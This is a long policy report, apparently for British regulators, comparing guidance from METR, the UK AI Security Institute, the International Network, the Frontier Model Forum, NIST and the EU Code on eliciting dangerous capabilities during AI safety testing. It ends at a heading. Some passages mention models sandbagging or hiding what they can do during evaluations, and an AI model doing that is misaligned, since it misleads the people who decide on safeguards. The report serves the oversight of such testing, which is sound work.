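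None of this changes METR's rules for sorting failures or deciding when to stop, which appear to be the same as in March 2024, when METR used GPT-4 as its example of a reference model.

### The UK institute's protocol

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its elicitation protocol for its own staff. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising elicitation experiments across the institute, so that researchers could reproduce and compare each other's results. AISI published the protocol on 16 July 2025, according to its *Science of Evaluations* page. The protocol was a step towards firmer advice than AISI gave in October 2024, when it described its thoughts on outside testing as "not intended to provide robust recommendations".

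The protocol treats elicitation as a scientific experiment. Before starting, researchers choose a type of analysis, run a small pilot study and establish a baseline so they can tell whether an elaborate scaffold has helped. They also guard against data leakage, in which information about the final test items gets into the tuning, and allow for differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for scoring.

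AISI wants its researchers to report negative as well as positive results in a common format, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. Such records would also help a regulator, because an inspector who sees only a developer's best set-up cannot tell whether it came from a long search or a first attempt. A record of twelve methods that did not help would be much better evidence that the developer had tried.

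AISI's separate advice on prompts and scaffolds is that researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools appropriately, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve its performance, such as having it reason step by step. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as "evolving norms" and has set up a working group to coordinate them. This is consistent with its description of elicitation as partly a craft. It also makes inspection difficult, because an inspector could easily check whether researchers ran a pilot but would struggle to establish that they had exhausted the useful prompts.

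The public post gives each of these topics only a sentence or two and leaves the detail to a linked checklist. An inspector could not hold a developer to the post alone, because it does not specify what counts as an adequate baseline or how large a pilot should be.

AISI also hopes to use elicitation for forecasting. If extensive work on today's model brings out a new ability, a later model may have that ability with much less help. METR's safety margin rests on similar reasoning, but AISI describes forecasting as an area of interest and offers no method for calculating a margin.

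AISI has since added to this advice. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists under-elicitation among the problems that make a pass rate hard to interpret on its own, which supports METR's insistence on reading the failed runs. AISI also reported in 2026 that larger inference budgets raise measured ability, and it released a tool that allocates more computation to uncertain results and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough. Its Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, explains how others can build a similar testing system and links to the code where it exists.

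### The International Network's best practice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for points of agreement. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted the meeting, and NIST (2026) called the result a "preliminary consensus".

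AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the International Network's members agreed. Most of it is general: testers should have clear objectives, report their methods and check the quality of their results. On elicitation, members agreed that testers should fit their approach to their purpose, which might be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.

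The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. *Best Practice* advises third-party evaluators on automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It builds on a NIST draft and repeatedly refers readers to that draft and to AISI's protocol for more detail.

The Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how testers mark them. The marking should be the same for every model. The conditions for producing answers can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since testers learn little about a model's abilities from a prompt that suits it badly. ARC Prize's two set-ups reflect the same choice about whether to vary the conditions.

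Evaluators who adjust the prompts or settings should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also keep a record of the settings they discarded. The Network pays particular attention to the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Sampling settings, which control the randomness of the model's word choices | Answers can vary between runs even with the main randomness setting at zero. |
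| Reasoning effort | More effort generally improves results but costs more. |
| The company serving the model, and how it does so | The same model can perform materially differently with another provider. |
| Safeguards, and any attempts to bypass them | Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. |
| Number of attempts and method of scoring | Counting the best of several attempts measures something different from the average. |

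The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its score. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, if the attempts are independent. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the exact version of the test code, and a label showing whether each run was for debugging, tuning or the final score. They should read transcripts for misunderstandings, refusals and cheating, such as looking up the answers online. These instructions are sensible, and an inspector who isn't an expert in elicitation could check whether most of them were followed.

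### Working through a 200-item test

The Network calls testing a model on the same data used to adjust the set-up "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It recommends dividing the items into three separate groups:

- **Exploratory set:** a few items, perhaps two to five, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves.
- **Tuning set:** typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
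- **Evaluation set:** typically 20–30% of the items, for the final score only. This is the held-out set.

The separation matters because a prompt can score well on the tuning questions by luck. Suppose testers try 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 questions, and each would score 50% in the long run. If the prompts' errors were independent, the highest score would probably be around 63%, and testers who reported it would overstate the model's performance by about 13 percentage points. In tests for dangerous abilities, overstating what a model can do is usually safer than understating it. But a set-up that fits the tuning questions too closely can also do worse on new ones, which would make the model look safer than it is.

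Testers could split a 200-question benchmark into an exploratory set of five, a tuning set of 145 and an evaluation set of 50. The final score would then come from only 50 questions. If the model answered 25 of them correctly, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, twice the margin for the same score on all 200. The table compares this split with others, assuming one attempt per question and a score near 50%.

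| Exploratory | Tuning | Evaluation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 155 | 40 | ±15 points |
| 5 | 145 | 50 | ±14 points |
| 5 | 140 | 55 | ±13 points |
| 5 | 60 | 135 | ±8 points |

The last row departs from the suggested percentages, but the Network would probably allow it. A footnote in its guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. If 60 questions are enough to choose a good prompt, the testers have little reason to use another 85 for tuning.

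The difference could easily affect a safety decision. Suppose a developer has promised to tighten its security if a model might score 60% or more. If the model scores 50% on 50 evaluation questions, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, so the developer cannot rule out that it has reached the threshold. With 135 questions, the range narrows to about 42% to 58%, which is low enough for the developer to rule that out.

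Under METR's example protocol, if the range of uncertainty includes the threshold, testers either rerun all the tasks until it no longer does, with a statistical correction for deciding when to stop based on the results, or treat the model as over the threshold. Repeating the questions reduces the uncertainty that comes from the model's varying answers, but not the uncertainty about whether these 50 questions fairly represent everything the testers wanted to measure.

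Suppose that six of the 25 wrong answers were refusals. Under METR's guidelines, the testers could count them as successes, which would raise the score to 62% and put the model over the threshold. The Network tells evaluators to document the problem and consider rerunning that part of the test, but it has no rule for counting refusals as successes. Two careful teams could therefore report different scores from the same answers.

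### What the Network leaves out

The Network's document covers only tests that already exist, and mainly those in which a model answers questions. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), an Australian government summary, confirms that it excludes the following:

- agentic tests, in which a model uses tools or works through long tasks
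- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something
- expert assessments of specialised abilities
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- open-world tests
- the design of new tests and the interpretation of results

These omissions are serious for anyone worried about dangerous models. Testers need to let a model work as an agent to judge whether it could break into a company's computer network, and they would ideally run an uplift study to judge whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Because the Network leaves out interpretation, it gives no advice on adding a safety margin to a score.

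The Network says many of its practices also apply to agentic tests, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for advice on problems such as scaffold design. Its recommended documents include METR's 2024 example protocol.

Members have also left open how much a tester with little money must do. The document leaves unresolved whether cheaper versions of a test, which use less computation, count as good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a French proposal that evaluators should first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light testing and go deeper if they find something. That seems a reasonable way to save money, but light testing could easily miss an ability that appears only after serious elicitation, in which case evaluators would not test further.

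*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), calls on testers to publish enough information for others to understand and trust the results. AISI's summary of the post adds an exception for details that could help an attacker, such as the questions in a chemical weapons test. A regulator could ask to see those details privately.

After the July meeting in Seoul, AISI said that the Network would work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

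## What do the Frontier Model Forum and NIST tell testers to do?

The Frontier Model Forum and NIST cover kinds of testing that the International Network left out, including red-teaming and uplift studies. The Forum describes how its member companies decide whether a model is dangerous. NIST has published three relevant drafts, on the misuse of AI models, automated benchmarks and uplift studies.

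The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the first in a series of technical reports, covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, mainly helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks, and doing AI research without human help. Several developers have promised to add safeguards if a model reaches certain levels of these abilities, and they use capability assessments to find out whether it has.

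The Frontier Model Forum calls its account a "snapshot" and says any method that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions "may be equally valid". HSE expects an alternative method to match recognised good practice, but the Forum doesn't identify a standard method, so a developer using an alternative would have nothing definite to match.

### Three kinds of assessment

| Assessment | What testers do | What counts as evidence of low risk | Time needed |
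|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already assessed. | The new model is weaker than one the developer judged safe without safeguards, or similar to one that safeguards made safe, and it will get similar safeguards. | Days |
| Bottleneck | Test for a specific ability that experts think stands between an attacker and severe harm. | The model lacks at least one such ability. | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results raise concerns |
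| Threat simulation | Act out a large part of an attack in safe conditions, often comparing people who have the model with people who don't. | The model gives little help in realistic conditions. | No set period, but the work is extremely resource intensive |

Relative assessments rely on the assumption that general skills, such as scientific reasoning, improve roughly in step with dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to use the same prompting techniques on every model they compare, and to check that low scores don't come from refusals or sandbagging.

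Testing every model the same way makes the comparison fair, but it can hide a large improvement. A developer that compared its models only on a minimal set-up could easily miss a gain as large as the one GPT-6 Astra showed on ARC-AGI-3's adapted set-up. The Frontier Model Forum partly allows for this by saying that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it looks weaker on ordinary benchmarks.

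A new model that scores somewhat higher than its predecessor can also go without closer testing if it seems far from a dangerous level. This is reasonable for one release, but small gains add up. If each of five successive models scores four points more than the one before, the fifth will be 20 points above the model that testers originally examined in depth. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers may decide in advance how much improvement or time will trigger a fuller assessment. An inspector should therefore ask when the developer last did a fuller assessment, as well as how the new model compares with its predecessor.

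Bottleneck assessments test dangerous abilities more directly. If experts think a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices from making a biological weapon, testers check whether the model can supply that skill. They often compare the results with expert performance. If a novice using the model still performs far below expert level on a key task, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains.

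The reasoning is sound if an attacker needs the missing ability. But experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, and a model that fails to invent a new biological threat may still help in ways nobody tested. Attackers can also use more than one model. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that has good ideas but struggles with practical details, and another with the opposite strengths. Each might fail the test on its own, but an attacker using both could get past the bottleneck.

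In a threat simulation, testers don't have to guess which ability matters most. They might ask one group of biology novices to carry out a harmless version of a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and another group to do it with ordinary online resources. The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift. Researchers can combine it with estimates of how many people might attempt an attack and how likely they would be to succeed outside the laboratory.

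A simple version of this calculation multiplies the number of attempts by the increase in the chance of success. Suppose one person a year attempts an attack, and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years on average. If poor elicitation makes the 3% look like 2%, the estimate falls by half. Real estimates are much less certain, and the Frontier Model Forum says there is no established consensus on how to make them.

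Simulations can also overstate the risk, because participants get a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker might struggle to obtain. They can understate it too, because a study with few participants may miss a real effect, or the model might be more useful in a slightly different scenario.

### How a developer moves between them

Developers typically exempt a model from all of these assessments if they expect it to score well below the most advanced models on broad tests of reasoning and practical work. Some also exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the model specializes in a worrying area, such as biological sequence data.

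For the rest, the Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence:

1. The developer compares the new model with one it has already assessed.
2. If the comparison cannot show that the risk is low, the developer tests for bottlenecks.
3. If the model can get past every bottleneck the experts have identified, the developer runs a threat simulation or adds safeguards as a precaution.

Developers may depart from this order or run several assessments at once. For instance, they might run an uplift study early to check whether a supposed bottleneck stops people. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that it may be better to run threat simulations periodically, to judge the risk from current models in general, than to repeat them for every release.

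This sequence saves money, but a mistake in the cheapest test can end the process. Most of the Frontier Model Forum's detailed advice on elicitation is about bottleneck assessments, so it may never be applied to a model that passes the initial comparison. The Forum says developers may choose to err toward sending too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

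When early results suggest little risk, developers may give the model to trusted partners or a limited group of users while they continue testing. This could be a sensible way to manage misuse by ordinary customers, but it offers less protection against a model that acts dangerously by itself or a sophisticated group that steals the weights.

### The Forum's elicitation practices

For bottleneck assessments, the Frontier Model Forum wants testers to find out what an attacker could get from the model, which may be much more than the model does in ordinary use. It says testers should match the amount of elicitation to what relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their money, skills and access.

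The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an earlier brief, gives two examples of such attackers. One abuses the model through the developer's online service. The other steals the weights but lacks the computation or data to fine-tune them much. The brief advises against assuming an attacker with unlimited resources.

This gives testers a reason to stop, which they otherwise lack. But how much testing they need then depends on which attacker they plan for. A developer that plans only for amateurs could stop after trying some common prompts, while one that worries about a hostile government would need to do far more. A regulator would have to examine this choice before judging whether the testing was adequate.

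Among the common practices it describes, the Frontier Model Forum says testers should use a model identical or very similar to the release version, including its important fine-tuning. Some developers are exploring whether they can test an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training) and use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within limits. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable, so developers make cautious assumptions about how much the model might change.

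Testers should also work with the company's post-training team, the people who turn the raw model into a usable product. That team is likely to know which prompts and tools work best, and whether an outsider could realistically find them. This gives in-house testers an advantage, because an independent tester may spend days discovering what the team could quickly explain.

Developers also keep "low-refusal" models solely for testing. These versions have weaker safety restrictions, and developers may train them further in the dangerous subject. Even attackers with few resources can often get around ordinary refusals, so the Frontier Model Forum expects this practice to remain necessary until developers make their safeguards much harder to bypass.

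When the model fails a task, testers should work out what kind of limitation caused the failure:

- **Easy to fix:** the prompt was poor or a tool did not work properly.
- **Fixable by some attackers:** a particular attacker might overcome the limitation in some situations, but not consistently.
- **Fundamental:** the model lacks an ability that the task really requires.

METR's guidelines sort failures similarly, but the Frontier Model Forum has no rule like METR's for counting an easily fixed failure as a success.

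Comparisons with human experts need similar care, because experts' scores depend on their time limit, their access to reference material, their incentives, and whether they have the right expertise. A developer that gave its experts generous conditions and its model poor tools could make the model look safely below human level.

Elicitation techniques often improve quickly after a model is released. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving "buffer room" for future improvements, limiting how long a result remains valid, or both. A developer can also state when it will reassess the model. The Forum does not say how large the buffer should be or when a result should expire, and METR does not specify the size of its safety margin either.

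The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model is only slightly better than earlier ones, testers may be able to estimate the effect of elicitation from previous assessments. For example, if tools added ten points to the last model's score, testers might assume a similar gain this time. Relying on this estimate alone seems risky, because gains from one combination of model and software may not carry over to another, as GPT-6 Astra's results showed.

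The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, another earlier brief, adds that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a result. It recommends that testers try several kinds of prompt for each task, perhaps using software to generate them. It also recommends publishing some test questions and keeping the others private, so that outside experts can examine the method without letting future models memorise the whole test.

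Some developers write down their methods, scoring rules and planned analysis before they begin, which makes it harder to change the rules after an unwelcome result. The Frontier Model Forum adds that registering these plans in advance may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. Keeping a dated record of each change and the reason for it would probably solve most of that problem.

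### NIST's advice on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, is the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The guidelines apply to large, general-purpose models that people could use to cause serious harm, and cover the stages from planning a model to responding to misuse after release.

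The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, by studying "proxy models", existing models likely to have similar abilities. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger safeguards, developers should consider testing more often during development. The institute also tells developers to list who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, and where the model could help.

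The U.S. AI Safety Institute is unusually direct about elicitation during testing. It says developers should "maximize model performance" by changing prompts, improving the scaffold, fine-tuning the model or using other means. If an attacker could devote more effort or resources to this than the testers did, the developer must allow for the difference when interpreting the result.

These two recommendations work well together. Suppose testers spend two weeks on a model, while a criminal group could spend six months. The testers should get the best result they can in their two weeks, then assume that the group could do better. The draft calls this allowance a "margin of safety", but defines it as a buffer that a developer "may choose to leave" and gives no formula for it.

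The draft's advice on red-teaming offers a more practical way to create a margin. If a red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can give it extra access to the model or divide a difficult task into easier pieces. Any substitute task should be at least as easy as the harmful act it represents. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends this for testing safeguards, but it would also suit elicitation. Making a test easier is often simpler than deciding how many points to add to the score afterwards.

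An appendix compares types of test, from written questions to experiments in a physical laboratory. Letting the model use tools on written questions may give a better idea of how it performs in realistic conditions. Easier tasks can be useful too. If a model fails a task that experts think is much simpler than the dangerous one, that is evidence that it cannot do the dangerous one either, but only if the testers elicited the model properly on the easier task.

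Like the Forum, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lets developers begin with tests that need few resources and move to ones that need more if the results are inconclusive or worrying. But it asks for more explanation when a developer uses a different method. In an approach close to HSE's, the developer can provide similar documentation and explain why its alternative is at least as effective as the suggested practice.

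The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft is more lenient than British law in allowing implementation to vary with a developer's size and resources. HSE disregards both, so a British regulator could not adopt that part unchanged.

### NIST's advice on benchmarks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science used this draft in preparing its own best-practice document. The draft covers only automated benchmark evaluations of language models and AI agents. NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established and which were still emerging, a distinction that would matter a great deal to a regulator.

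*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft's main recommendations. Evaluators should first state what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then explain whether each benchmark measures this directly or is only a proxy for it. For example, a test of virology knowledge is at best a proxy for the ability to help somebody in a laboratory.

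Next, evaluators design the protocol, or the procedures for running the test. According to Smith, the draft's principles include making results comparable across models and relevant to real use, controlling costs, and preventing cheating.

How to control for cost depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing between two models needs to know whether one did better only because it used ten times the budget. A tester looking for dangerous abilities should usually allow the larger inference budget if an attacker could afford it. The tester should still report the cost, but should not limit the model just to make the comparison cleaner.

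Internet access creates a similar conflict. Smith reports that NIST considers this choice especially important, because a model may find the benchmark's answers online. But a real attacker would have internet access, and a model tested without it may look less useful than it is. If the budget allows, testers should probably test both with and without access. They could also block only the pages that contain the answers, though they may not find every such page.

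Cheating can be hard to detect when an agent works for hours. In separate advice on agent tests, NIST recommends closing loopholes in tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and agreeing on which tools each benchmark permits. It also suggests using AI tools to help examine transcripts, because reading every one by hand may take too long and spot checks can miss rare behaviour.

Smith says the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, which show how uncertain a score is, and avoiding claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured. If a model fails 200 biology questions under particular test conditions, for example, the developer would need further evidence before saying that it cannot help with a weapon.

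The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that regulators, insurers and certification bodies increasingly rely on test results, and asks NIST to expand the draft to address tests used for certification. That would bring the guidance closer to what a safety regulator needs, since an inspector has to decide whether a result is good enough as well as understand how the testers produced it.

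### Measuring how much a model helps people

In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on another draft, SP 2400-801. It extends NIST's work from automated benchmarks to uplift studies, and comments close on 22 February 2027. ("SI" appears to refer to super intelligence, a heading that NIST now uses on its website.)

Guidance on these studies would fill a large gap. The U.S. AI Safety Institute explains that people and AI systems often cannot divide a task neatly between them, in which case only testing them together gives a directly meaningful measure of their performance.

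Elicitation is harder in these studies because the participants do much of it themselves. Novices who write poor prompts or give up too soon make the model look less helpful than it could be. Testers can train them first, but too much training makes them less like the novices the study is supposed to assess. The right amount of training depends on how much practice a real attacker would have.

Testers also need enough participants to detect a difference. Suppose 20% of novices complete a task without the model and 40% complete it with the model. A standard calculation shows that testers need about 82 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 in each group, they would miss it roughly 70% of the time. If the model raises the success rate only to 30%, they need nearly 300 in each group for the same 80% chance.

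A small study that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if it is otherwise excellent. But recruiting 600 novices and giving them laboratory time for every new model would be extremely expensive, which helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically.

### Testing one model under both sets of guidance

To see how the guidance would work in practice, suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Its last model scored 55% on a benchmark of practical biology questions, and the developer released it without the extra safeguards. The new model scores 63%.

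Under AI 800-1, the developer would have started before training by using the old model to forecast the new one's abilities and listing ways people might misuse them. Under the Forum's approach, the new model's higher score means the developer cannot clear it simply by calling it weaker than the old one. The developer could still stop testing there if it believed both models were far from dangerous. Suppose it thinks the new model is close to dangerous and moves on to a bottleneck assessment.

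The developer chooses 200 questions about problems in virology experiments, on which human experts average 45%. The release version of the model scores 28%. A low-refusal version scores 34%, and better prompts and tools raise this to 38%. Both the Forum and NIST support this extra work. If the developer had stopped at 28%, it would have measured a 17-point gap between the model and the experts, when the gap was at most seven points.

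Even the score of 38% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the model's true performance on questions like these could be as high as 45%, the experts' average. Any allowance for better techniques that may appear after release would raise that estimate further. The developer would struggle to argue that the model is "well below expert level", though neither body says exactly how far below is enough.

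| Decision | What the Frontier Model Forum suggests | What NIST's drafts suggest | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model to test | A version very close to the release, and a low-refusal version | Versions during training, after training and inside the finished product | How much the model may change before it needs another test |
| How much elicitation to do | Enough to match realistic attackers | As much as possible, with an allowance for attackers who could do more | The attackers to consider, the number of attempts and the inference budget |
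| How to treat failures | Separate easily fixed problems from fundamental limits | Explain uncertainties and the limits of the tests | Whether a fixable failure counts as a success |
| How to interpret the score | Allow for measurement error and later improvements | Report uncertainty and avoid broad claims | The size of the buffer and the level that triggers safeguards |
| Whether to test further | Consider a threat simulation if no bottleneck remains | Use more precise tests if cheaper ones are inconclusive or worrying | Whether to run an uplift study, and how large to make it |

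The developer could now pay for an uplift study or add the safeguards without one. If the safeguards are ready and work well, adding them may be the better choice, because even a large study might be inconclusive. The Frontier Model Forum's approach allows this precaution but doesn't require it at 38%, so another company with the same score might release its model without the safeguards.

A hacking threshold would require different tests but leave many of the same choices open. Testers would give the model a computer and ask it to break into a practice system. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these exercises represent only part of a real attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists an authorised attempt to compromise a real computer system as a closer match. The developer would still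 have to choose the tools, the time limit and the number of attempts, and a model that fails after an hour might well succeed if testers let it run overnight.

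## Does any of this guidance carry official authority?

No regulator appears to have accepted any of these documents as a way to meet a legal duty, so none fully passes the authority test. Most partly pass because a government or an industry body issued them. But lawmakers have started to rely on guidance of this kind, and an EU code for AI developers includes a specific requirement on elicitation.

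### Who stands behind each document

| Document | Issuer | Can the issuer compel developers? | Status in December 2026 | Authority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guidelines | US non-profit | No | Version 0.1 | Fail |
| Frontier Model Forum's technical report | Industry association | No | Published as a "snapshot" | Partly pass |
| AI Security Institute's protocol | Part of the UK government | Apparently not | Published, but written for its own staff | Partly pass |
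| International Network's *Best Practice* | Nine countries and the EU | No | Final | Partly pass |
| AI 800-1, AI 800-2 and SP 2400-801 | NIST, a US government agency | No | Drafts | Partly pass |

METR's guidelines are the most detailed of the group, but they fail this test because it concerns who backs a document, not how good its methods are. METR has gained a little standing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which recommends its example protocol. But the Network did not say that following the protocol is enough for a developer, and it has no power to decide that.

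The Frontier Model Forum has a stronger claim to official authority than METR, even though its members are the companies whose models need testing. HSE can recognise guidance from an industry body, and the Forum, unlike METR, has members it can speak for. But a regulator would gain little by recognising the Forum's report, because the report leaves developers free to use other methods.

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, appears to have no statutory powers, so developers give it access to their models by agreement. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code remarked in July 2025 that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce", in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

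HSE can recognise guidance from other government departments whether or not they enforce anything. The bigger obstacle is that the institute wrote its protocol for its own researchers. Somebody would have to rewrite it as instructions for companies before an inspector could use it.

Governments back the International Network, but they have not agreed to be bound by its guidance. Each member can decide whether to use it.

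### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST's guidance comes from a centre that has had three names in under three years. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which issued AI 800-1. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that CAISI would stay within the agency and be industry's main contact for testing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick had told an awards ceremony in May that people would want somewhere to check whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it".

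In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That is probably why CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name, by late November. The new name does not mean that the center tests only AI systems more intelligent than people.

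NIST's AI centre still works with industry on a voluntary basis. Its official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the job of helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of dangerous abilities. The centre must also represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A British regulator could still use NIST's methods, but it should not expect NIST to support making them compulsory for American companies.

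NIST also appears not to have finalised AI 800-2 or AI 800-1. Its list of updates, which goes up to the uplift consultation of late November, includes no final version of either. Comments on the initial draft of AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and the International Network's own guidance, published in July, still linked to that draft. The second draft of AI 800-1 is older, from January 2025.

Finalising the drafts would settle their wording, but they would still only "partly pass". NIST describes the contents of AI 800-2 as "preliminary best practices" for voluntary adoption, and even a final voluntary guideline would need a regulator to recognise it.

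### What the EU requires on elicitation

The EU comes closest to setting a legal standard for elicitation. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not specify the protocols, but a code of practice fills in some of the detail.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the Code's safety and security chapter after nine months of drafting, with comments from developers, civil society and independent experts. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. Its main phrases are short enough to give exactly:

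| Wording of Appendix 3.2 | What it asks of a developer |
|---|---|
| "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | Use methods from the forefront of the field, even if most competitors do not. |
| "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | Look for reasons why the test might understate the model. |
| "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)" | Check whether the model is hiding what it can do. |
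| "adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools" | Vary the inference budget and the software around the model. The appendix also names fine-tuning and prompt engineering, all as examples. |
| "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" | Do at least as well as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario could. |
| "match the expected use context" | Test the model with the kind of scaffold and tools that its users will have. |

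The last two are minimum requirements, and they cover different dangers. A criminal group might fine-tune a stolen model, while an ordinary customer might connect the model to a powerful set of office tools that a criminal group would have little reason to build.

The Code's use of "state of the art" is a problem for anyone hoping to rely on published guidance. Its glossary defines the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever developers of these models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. If every leading developer endorsed one elicitation document, that document would be best practice under the Code, but Appendix 3.2 would still set a higher standard.

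Britain's HSE uses "best practice" for a standard above the legal minimum, but under the EU Code a developer can follow best practice on elicitation and still fall short of the Code's requirements. A company operating in both Britain and the EU could easily confuse the two meanings.

Developers may, however, use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. They can also run lighter tests during development that need not meet Appendix 3, as long as they do a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

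Appendix 3.4 adds requirements on resources, which an inspector could check more easily. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, enough computation for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can fix the bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The appendix says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods, to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. It gives no figure for computation or the number of attempts, so two developers could claim to comply after very different amounts of work.

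### What legal effect the EU Code has

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission concluded on 1 August 2025 that the Code adequately covers the relevant duties in the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Signatories can therefore use the Code to show that they meet those duties. Developers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

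The Code is much like good practice in Britain, but its objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. It also lacks the special effect that an Approved Code of Practice has in British criminal cases.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories may also withdraw at any time, and that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, will review the Code at least every two years. The Commission could give the Code more force under Article 56(6) of the Act (reproduced online by the German data-protection firm DATUREX), which allows it to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

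The AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office can demand access to models and that the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

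The Code requires signatories to keep track of why they chose a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method and to explain the choice on request. The office could therefore ask why a developer left refusals in its results when METR has published rules for correcting them. METR's guidelines would then matter as evidence of what careful testers do, even though METR has no authority of its own.

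The International Network has a slightly stronger claim to official authority. When identifying the risks a model might pose, signatories must consider relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, and the Code cites the Network, under its old name, as an example. But the clause covers only risk identification, so even an endorsement under it would not make the Network's advice on elicitation a recognised method.

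None of this binds a developer in Great Britain. But if a company already meets Appendix 3.2 for its European customers, a British inspector could reasonably ask why the same model was tested less before its release in Britain. The company could hardly argue that the extra testing was impracticable.

### California and New York

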